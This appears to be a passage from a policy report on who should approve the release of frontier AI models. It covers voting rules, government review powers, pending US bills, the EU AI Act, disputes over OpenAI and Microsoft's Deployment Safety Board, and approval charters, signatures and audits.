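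O'Hare's preferred design does not use votes. A neutral body checks each correction against test cases that no party chose. The network stores each party's corrections in a separate part, so the body can remove one correction without changing the others. Ordinary retraining mixes changes together, so to undo one, a developer usually has to restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did, or train again.

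These results give reason to be cautious about voting rules, but they are a weak measure of how often the rules fail. The 16% figure comes from artificial records and would change with the amount of error in them. The main artificial test used a network with only 79 adjustable numbers, far simpler than a language model. O'Hare also runs the company developing the alternative to voting, and that alternative depends on neutral test cases that do not yet exist for any known application.

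## Giving a government a say before release

A developer's own approvers usually have a stake in the launch through their shares, salaries or standing with the chief executive. Government officials rarely have these interests, and they may know about threats the company doesn't know about. They can take part in a release decision in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the government does nothing.

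### Four kinds of power

With *early access*, officials test a model before its launch and can warn the developer, but they can't stop the launch. A *power to block* lets them stop a launch that would otherwise go ahead. If the law requires *approval*, the developer has to wait until the government agrees. A *power of withdrawal* lets officials take a model off the market after its release.

| Government's role | If it is silent or late | If its officials disagree |
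|---|---|---|
| Early access | The developer may launch | The developer may launch |
| Power to block | The developer may launch | The developer may launch unless the official who holds the power uses it |
| Approval required | The model waits, unless the law treats silence as a yes | The model waits, unless one official can approve it alone |
| Power of withdrawal | The model stays in use | The model stays in use unless the official who holds the power uses it |

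If a law requires government approval but grants it automatically when the government doesn't respond by a deadline, as with electricity rates at FERC, it works much like a temporary power to block.

Suppose a developer uses the two-of-three rule from the earlier examples, so it would release 10.4% of unsafe models and hold back 10.4% of safe ones. A government reviewer, who is independently wrong 20% of the time, then checks every model the developer wants to release. If the reviewer always answers in time, a power to block and an approval requirement give the same results. The last two rows show what happens if the reviewer misses half the deadlines.

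| Arrangement | Wrong release | Wrong hold | Loss if C = 100 | Loss if C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No government role | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Either power, always on time | 2.1% | 28.3% | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Power to block, late half the time | 6.2% | 19.4% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Approval required, late half the time | 1.0% | 64.2% | 0.66 | 0.61 |

If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong hold, a reviewer who answers on time cuts the loss by about 40%. But an approval requirement with a reviewer who is late half the time is slightly worse than no government role. The table overstates the loss under approval laws because it counts every late answer as a full wrong hold, when many would delay release by only a few weeks.

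When the government stays silent, the developer's decision is the only evidence about the model. With the usual 5% share of unsafe models, a yes from the developer's two-of-three panel raises the odds that the model is safe from 19 to 1 to about 164 to 1. Silence should therefore mean release unless a wrong release is more than 164 times as bad as a wrong hold. If commercial pressure led the developer to release half of its unsafe models instead of a tenth, the odds would be only about 34 to 1, and waiting would be better if a wrong release were more than 34 times as bad.

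### What the June order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, provides for early government access to AI models without a veto over their release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

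The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have it to themselves.

The order also has no procedure for handling a government objection. Since taking part is voluntary, a developer may launch even if officials object, disagree or never reply. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute.

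This disclaimer protects developers less than it may seem to. It applies only to one section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer under pressure to delay a launch could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

The order avoids ties over which models are covered by leaving that decision to the NSA's director. It also required the Treasury, War (formerly Defense) and Homeland Security departments to design the voluntary framework together within 60 days, but it has no rule for resolving disagreements among them.

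### What happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government intervened twice before the framework was due on August 1. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and the government's action as a ban on foreigners using it. In practice, nobody could use Fable 5, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes the effect as a worldwide suspension of access.

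According to Sexton, the withdrawal came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told officials who had played no part in the earlier safety tests. The withdrawal did not follow a systematic evaluation. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that talks with Amazon's chief executive led to the crackdown. Anthropic's models returned on July 1, after 19 days, but the administration did not explain its decision or describe what had made the model safe.

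Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether withdrawing the model for 19 days was a sensible precaution or a mistake. A jailbreak can be a good reason to withdraw a model, and 19 days is fairly short, but Sexton notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and stayed on the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic over their dispute about military uses of Claude. The unequal treatment fits that suspicion but does not prove it, since officials might have had no similar report about GPT-5.5.

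The episode also shows that a government can be divided without holding a vote. One group of officials had helped test the model, and another ordered its withdrawal. Approval from one agency gives a developer little certainty if another agency can reverse it the following week.

Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organizations that the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not want such vetting to become "the long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider release.

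The order provides for developers to choose trusted partners with the government's help, but not for them to need the government's agreement before going further. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described GPT-5.6 on June 29 as waiting for government approval. Under the order, a developer is free to launch if the government doesn't respond, but in practice the lack of a response had come to put the launch on hold.

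The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had in practice created an involuntary system of approval before release, and treats both cases as confirmation. They are good evidence that refusing a request could harm a developer's business. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose access to its market, so it had reason to agree even if no law required it to. But there were only two cases, within a month of each other and before the framework existed, so they are weaker evidence about how the framework itself works.

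That is hard to find out because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and then declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That October, Conner (2026) was still asking in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders who cannot read the rule can't check whether officials met a deadline or treated two developers alike.

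### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three bills to replace this improvised system. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ in who has to act before a model can be released.

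| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What can stop a release | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors | An order from the Commerce Secretary | The launch goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Private auditors | Lack of government approval | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary | The launch probably goes ahead if the model has met the standards |

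Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each of the largest developers would have to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private auditor with a federal license. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release.

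The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve specific dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

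The auditors would apply a different test, assessing whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Failing that test alone would not justify an emergency order, so a model could apparently fail it and still go on sale. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone, auditor or official, to decide before launch whether to block a model.

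The Secretary's provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the restrictions would lapse and the developer could release the model. A developer could also ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal district court in Washington and the appeals court above it.

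These rules would have given Anthropic much more protection in June. The Secretary would have had to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The emergency power would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which should rule out export controls for that purpose. Officials could still try to justify export controls on other grounds.

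Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, but the revised one would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the administration already does. Private auditors would evaluate the models, but their approval would not replace the government's.

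Under a law that requires approval before release, a developer's main worry is an agency that never answers. Unless a statute provides otherwise, US administrative law lets courts overturn an arbitrary refusal and order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed. But a model can become outdated before such a lawsuit ends, so a fixed deadline for the agency's decision would protect a developer better than a right to sue.

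The SAFE AI Act draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and again before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. This would give the government a say in whether to pause development as well as whether to release a model.

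The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. During that time, the government could stop a model that looked dangerous, but it would not yet have the full system of standards and tests for identifying dangerous models.

None of the three is law. The July FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released its text as a discussion draft on December 2, and Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act the next day. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to start again.

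Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Yet after the June withdrawal, Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. A developer can sincerely support that principle and still prefer a version that would seldom delay its own models.

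### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not require approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. Developers of models that pose what the act calls systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

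The Commission can then ask for documents, run its own evaluation of the model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the Commission does nothing, the model stays on the market. The developer can challenge an order in the EU's courts.

The Commission needs an absolute majority of its 27 members to act, unless it has delegated the decision. At least 14 must therefore support a withdrawal, however many attend. Each EU country has one commissioner, but commissioners must act independently of their home governments, so they do not vote on behalf of their countries.

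CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety frameworks. That requirement leaves the release decision with the developer, so the MONITOR Act would move the US well beyond the EU, despite the EU's reputation for stricter regulation.

### How good an approver is a government?

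The main argument for giving a government a say is that it is independent of commercial pressure. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, arguing that AI companies cannot be trusted to write their own. The argument seems right about incentives, but officials also have to judge the evidence for themselves. If the government reviewer in the earlier example accepted the developer's conclusion half the time, wrong releases would fall from 10.4% to 6.2%, instead of to 2.1%.

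Private auditors have a similar weakness, because the developers they audit would pay them. Sexton warns that badly designed rules could turn them into rubber stamps. Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their pay, but those who spend years inside a company may still come to see things its way.

A government may also have evidence that nobody else can get. Intelligence agencies might know, for instance, that a terrorist group has everything it needs for a weapon except technical advice. A model that gives such advice would then be more dangerous than the developer could know. Sexton therefore wants intelligence agencies to take part in evaluations, and points out that private auditors would find it harder to get classified information. But a developer can't correct a mistake in evidence it isn't allowed to see. A government that relies on such evidence should at least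 show it to a judge, or to a company employee with security clearance.

The strongest objection is that officials may use the power for purposes other than safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, and could eventually use them to restrict speech. Sexton supports mandatory vetting but worries that giving the power directly to the executive branch invites White House interference.

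Political bias does more damage than ordinary mistakes. Suppose five developers submit equal numbers of models, and the government always decides on time but refuses every model from one developer it dislikes. Wrong releases would fall only from 2.1% to 1.7%, while wrong holds would rise from 28% to 43%. Published standards and court review would make such bias easier to detect. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the opposite, case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

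Delay is a more ordinary problem. Developers release models every few months, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, can take years to reach a decision. RANE warns that restrictions on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Sexton would address this by putting time limits on decisions to block a model, making them reversible where possible, and giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure new models first. These measures would reduce the harm from wrongly blocking a model, but they would not help if a defender's copy leaked.

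The government also has few people to do the work. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, which Sexton considers too small for reliable, systematic testing. Over three years, that comes to $45 million for all developers together, less than 0.5% of the $10 billion or more that a single developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI in the same period.

New laws could add duties faster than staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum essay, lists the office's tasks under the July bill, from licensing auditors and reviewing incident reports to advising the Secretary on emergency orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that one blueprint's requirement to review models before release binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to keep up. It adds that, with roughly five leading developers, the government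 could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, or about $20 million for each leading developer.

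## Making the decision bind, and checking that it did

An approver, whether a company officer or a government official, can stop a release only if someone asks for approval before launch. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint body, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models before release. In three known disputes about the board, nobody complained about how its members had voted.

### The Deployment Safety Board

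Microsoft's account of its safety policies for a British government summit (Microsoft, 2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021, before any law required such a review. The two companies agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in later products. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including by trying to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product that used the model.

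Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models that the board reviewed, but its description of the board omits the members, quorum and voting rule, and whether either company could block the other. If each company had the same number of seats, as would be natural for a joint board, any disagreement between them would have been a tie.

The three disputes involve different events, with different evidence for each, though news reports sometimes merge them. Below, "the safety board" means the joint body and "the directors" means the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

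### The test in India

Before GPT-4's public launch in March 2023, Microsoft tested the model with users in India without the safety board's approval. According to Windows Central, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Altman had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, confirmed in testimony during Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the test came before the safety board's review. She considered the risk small but thought the precedent mattered, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* takes the harm more seriously, arguing that the test's results entered later models' training data and may have affected those models permanently.

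It is less clear who was responsible. Mowshowitz writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the Journal's reporting, faults him only for not telling the directors. Microsoft does not mention the test in its description of the safety board. It says the board reviewed GPT-4, which could still be true because the review may have come after the test.

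### Three features and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Here the safety board had at least considered the model, and the dispute was about what it had decided. Altman might have misled the directors or misunderstood the decision; the summaries do not include his explanation. The directors had no quick way to check. If they had received the safety board's decisions directly, they could have seen the discrepancy the same day.

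### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided that the model did not need to go through the safety board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when asked whether what Altman had told her was true. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) adds that Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer at the company, gave her a different account. She then made sure that the model went through the board.

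Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that Altman had released the model without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's account contradicts this and is better evidence, because she was directly involved and spoke under oath. But she is also the source for much of the story. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who included the story in a memo to the directors, testified that he had heard it from her and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

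David Schizer, a nonprofit expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said a board could not accept what Molo alleged even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because an executive who skips a review does not yet know whether the model is safe.

### What the replies answer

Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", Silicon UK reported. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to the subject. It cited an outside review that found the directors did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security, according to Fortune (2024). That finding addresses why they dismissed him but does not establish whether the safety board had approved the other two features. In court, Altman gave a general answer: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios' *Altman and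 Musk put AI trust on trial*).

OpenAI's reply is also compatible with the directors' complaint. The directors could have thought the test in India was fairly harmless and still have lost confidence in a chief executive who did not tell them about it. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

The disputes were about whether anyone had to ask the safety board and what it had approved, and a stricter voting rule would have settled neither question. In the earlier examples, a board that requires two approvals out of three wrongly releases 10.4% of unsafe models. If one model in ten is released without going to the board, and these models are as likely to be unsafe as the rest, the figure rises to 19.4%. Requiring all three approvals would cut it only to 10.7%, still slightly worse than requiring two approvals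 and reviewing every model. It would also hold back 44% of safe models.

### The clauses of a charter

A written charter can settle most of these points before a dispute arises. The wording below is for a board of five that must approve each release.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Nobody may give people outside the company access to a new or changed model without a recorded approval or exemption. |
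| Doubtful cases | Any member can require a review. Only the board can grant an exemption, in writing and for a fixed period. |
| Content of an approval | Each approval names one version of the model, its features, its safeguards and its permitted users. |
| Quorum | Four members must take part, including at least one from the safety team. |
| Abstentions | Release needs three yes votes, however many members abstain. Anyone who abstains must explain why. |
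| Conflicts of interest | A member whose pay or job depends on the launch cannot vote. A deputy votes instead. |
| Vacancies | A deputy fills an empty seat immediately, and the directors appoint a new member within 60 days. |
| Deadlines | The board answers within ten working days of receiving a complete file. If it does not, the model waits and the directors take over the decision. |
| Reasons and dissent | Members record their votes and reasons by name. The board's secretary sends them to every director before the launch. |

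The coverage clause would have applied to the test in India, whatever Microsoft called it, but a narrower clause might not have. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), sample text that developers can adapt, requires a full assessment before a developer puts a model on the market, and a company could argue that a small trial does not count.

METR also requires a new assessment when a model's abilities, tendencies, configuration or uses change materially. It calls for lighter tests after each doubling of effective computing power in training, and before a new team gets access or the model gets new tools. These triggers are useful because staff can usually tell whether one has occurred. "Materially" is harder to apply, and people could easily disagree about whether an update such as GPT-4 Turbo is a material change.

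Someone other than the person who wants to launch should therefore decide doubtful cases. OpenAI now leaves them to its Safety Advisory Group. Letting any one member demand a review is like letting any one monitor stop a model. Few updates that need a review would be missed, but many trivial ones would be reviewed too. A short initial check would keep most of these reviews from causing much delay.

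An exemption should expire, because the reason for it can disappear. METR's sample text, for example, lets a developer skip the regular six-month reassessment if it will release a more capable model within a month. If the new model is late and the exemption has no end date, the old model could stay in use without being reassessed.

The clause on what an approval covers deals with the dispute over the three features, and it also matters whenever a board approves several things at once. If each of three features has an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, about one package in seven will contain at least one unsafe feature. The board should be able to approve or reject each feature separately, and then check that the approved features are safe in combination.

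### How an absence makes a tie

Suppose the five members would vote 3–2 for release. If one of the three supporters is absent or abstains, the vote becomes 2–2, and release is delayed because the charter above requires three yes votes. If one of the two opponents is absent instead, the vote is 3–1 and the model is still released.

Such absences are common. If each member is independently unavailable 10% of the time, all five can take part in 59% of votes and exactly four in 33%. At the usual error rates, losing one member raises the rate of wrong holds from 5.8% to 18.1%, and an equally accurate deputy brings it back to 5.8%.

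The charter should name deputies in advance, and the person who wants the launch should not choose them. Otherwise, that person could change the result by picking who replaces an absent member. Deputies should also replace members who miss a meeting without a good reason. With a quorum of four out of five, any two members could otherwise prevent a vote by staying away.

Vacancies can change who controls a board without anyone casting a vote. OpenAI's board once had nine directors. Mowshowitz argues that Altman let three allies leave without replacing them, and that this led to the struggle for control in 2023. A deadline for filling seats on a release board would make it harder for either side to benefit from leaving one empty.

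Conflicts of interest need a narrow definition. Many employees of an AI developer own shares in it, so excluding every shareholder could leave almost nobody inside the company to vote. The clearest conflicts involve people who run the product, earn a bonus from its launch or would be reviewing their own decisions. A chief executive on a safety committee, for example, would help judge launches they had approved themselves. Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

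The board should settle conflicts of interest before its members see the test results. If it waits until they know how each of them is likely to vote, someone can challenge one member's independence to turn a 3–2 vote into a tie.

### Deadlines and dissent

A launch date can put pressure on reviewers before they have seen any evidence. OpenAI invited employees to a party for GPT-4o before safety testing had begun, according to the Sun Journal. An anonymous source with knowledge of the events told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." Cancelling the party would have been embarrassing, though the invitation does not prove that OpenAI would have ignored a bad result.

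The review period should start when the board has a complete file, instead of being counted back from an announced launch date. A full set of tests often takes longer than the time typical for a single test. If a model needs eight tests, and each independently has a 90% chance of finishing within a week, all eight finish on time only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of cases, a developer that planned a one-week review has to either miss its launch date or decide on incomplete evidence.

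Written reasons are most useful when they reach the directors without passing through the chief executive. In the disputes over India and the three features, the directors depended on Altman to tell them what had happened, and in the Turbo dispute Murati depended on him for the lawyers' opinion. A charter could require lawyers to send such advice directly to the board, and the secretary to report any unapproved launch to every director. It should also protect dissenters from losing their seats or bonuses over their votes, since otherwise many will prefer to abstain.

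### Requiring signatures before publication

Software can enforce part of the charter by refusing to publish a model until enough approvers have signed. A simple version has four steps:

1. The software calculates a fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that in practice changes if anyone alters even one of the model's numbers.
2. It puts the fingerprint into a statement that also lists the approved features, safeguards and users.
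3. Each approver who agrees signs the statement with a private key, a secret number stored on a device that only the approver holds.
4. The publishing system checks the signatures against the approvers' public keys, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. It publishes the model only if enough signatures are valid and the files match the fingerprint.

The same system can require signatures from any three of five people or from two named people. It would also have exposed the problem with the GPT-4 features, because a statement that lists only one of the three features does not authorize the other two.

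A developer could instead encrypt the model and divide the decryption key among the approvers. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is 7 and there are three approvers. The developer draws a line that starts at a height of 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives the approvers one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two approvers can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but a single point fits a line from any starting height, so it reveals nothing about the key. If the rule requires three approvers to agree, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

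For releases, separate signatures are usually better than one key split into pieces. The signatures record who agreed, whereas a rebuilt key does not show whose pieces were used. Whoever rebuilds the key can also use it again without asking anyone.

Neither method can control a copy of the model outside the system. OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's servers, so a lock on OpenAI's publishing system might not have stopped the test in India. Microsoft's servers would have needed the same check. A partner contract should require that check and count a trial with outside users as a release.

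The people who maintain the software can also be a weak point. Suppose a release needs signatures from two of five approvers, and each approver's key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two keys are stolen in a year is about 0.1%. But if one administrator can change the list of approvers alone, and that account also has a 1% chance of being stolen, a thief is about ten times as likely to get in that way. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many signatures as releasing a model.

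Signatures make it harder for someone to claim an approval that was never given, as may have happened with two of the GPT-4 features. But a valid signature does not show that the approver read the file, understood it or felt free to refuse. The Challenger launch had the required written approvals, including one that Thiokol gave after overruling its own engineers.

The software should still let one authorized person switch off access to a model with a single signature.

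### Auditing the record

An auditor should start with a list of everything the company has released and then look for the matching approvals. Starting with the board's minutes would miss cases like the test in India, because the minutes contain only what reached the board.

| Measure | What to count | Possible warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing approvals | Releases with no matching approval or exemption | Any at all | Lost paperwork |
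| Splits | Cases where approvers' first written views differ | Almost none | Easy cases |
| Overrides | Recommendations that the final decider rejected | All of them favor release | Overcautious advisers |
| Reversals | Decisions that the company later changed | Holds lifted without new evidence | An error in the original file |
| Time to decision | Days from a complete file to a decision | A long file approved within an hour | A minor update |
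| Outcomes | Serious faults found after release | More faults than in similar models | Heavier use, which finds more faults |

The rate of splits is the easiest measure to compare with a prediction. Two independent approvers who are each wrong 20% of the time should disagree on 32% of models. If they disagreed only once in 20 decisions, the auditor should be suspicious, because such approvers would disagree that rarely only about 0.5% of the time. The auditor needs the views approvers wrote down before talking, since a good discussion will remove many disagreements.

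Near-constant agreement has two main explanations. Suppose two approvers disagree on 5% of models. They may share one judgment about 84% of the time and each be wrong on 20% of models. Or the cases may be so easy that each approver, judging independently, is wrong on only 2.6% of them. The votes alone look the same in both situations.

An auditor can test whether two approvers usually share a judgment or are independent and have easy cases by planting realistic files on models with known dangerous faults and seeing whether the approvers catch them. Approvers who usually share a judgment would both miss the fault in about 17.5% of the planted files, while independent approvers would both miss it in less than 0.1%. Over 20 files, the first pair would both miss three or four faults, and the second almost certainly none. The planted files have to be as hard as the real ones, and the approvers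 must not be able to recognize them.

Overrides that favor release should be counted separately from those that favor a hold. If a chief executive is equally likely to overrule the advisers in either direction, the chance that eight overrides all favor release is 1 in 256. The pattern is more worrying if the advisers approve most models, because the chief executive then has many more chances to overrule them in favor of a hold.

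Outcomes are a slow and incomplete test of an approval rule. Suppose a developer considers 20 models, each with a 5% chance of being unsafe. If it released them all without review, it would still have a 36% chance of releasing no unsafe model. With a two-of-three rule, the chance is 90%. A clean record over 20 models is therefore only weak evidence that the reviews work.

Wrong holds are even harder to find, because nobody outside the developer sees how a held model would have performed. A developer could ask new reviewers to reassess some of its old holds without telling them the original decision. It could also check whether rivals released similar models and what happened. Without checks like these, an audit will find only wrong releases, which will give board members a reason to become too cautious.

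### What outside reviewers can see

Some outside reviewers test the model instead of examining how the company decided to release it. METR's sample framework would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. These evaluators might discover that a model is dangerous, but they would not learn from testing it whether two of three approvers had objected to its release, or whether the approvers had been consulted at all.

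In version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic instead promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether both officers had approved a report and whether the board had received it, but would not assess whether the decisions were good. The company could therefore pass the review even if the officers had made a poor decision, as long as they had followed the procedures.

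A procedural review would still have helped in the disputes over the Deployment Safety Board, which were mostly about procedure. With access to the records, a reviewer could have compared the date of the test in India with the date of the board's decision, counted the approved features, and asked Kwon what the lawyers had advised.

Outsiders learned about the disputes from a newspaper, a podcast and a lawsuit. The trial produced sworn testimony, but only in 2026, more than three years after Altman told the directors about the three features. By then some witnesses could no longer remember important details. A yearly review would uncover such disputes much sooner, provided that the reviewer reports to the directors, can interview staff in private and can see the release log as well as the minutes.

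Developers could publish some of the results without revealing how their models work. In an annual statement, they might report 14 releases, three split votes, one override and no missing approvals, and have an outside reviewer confirm the counts.
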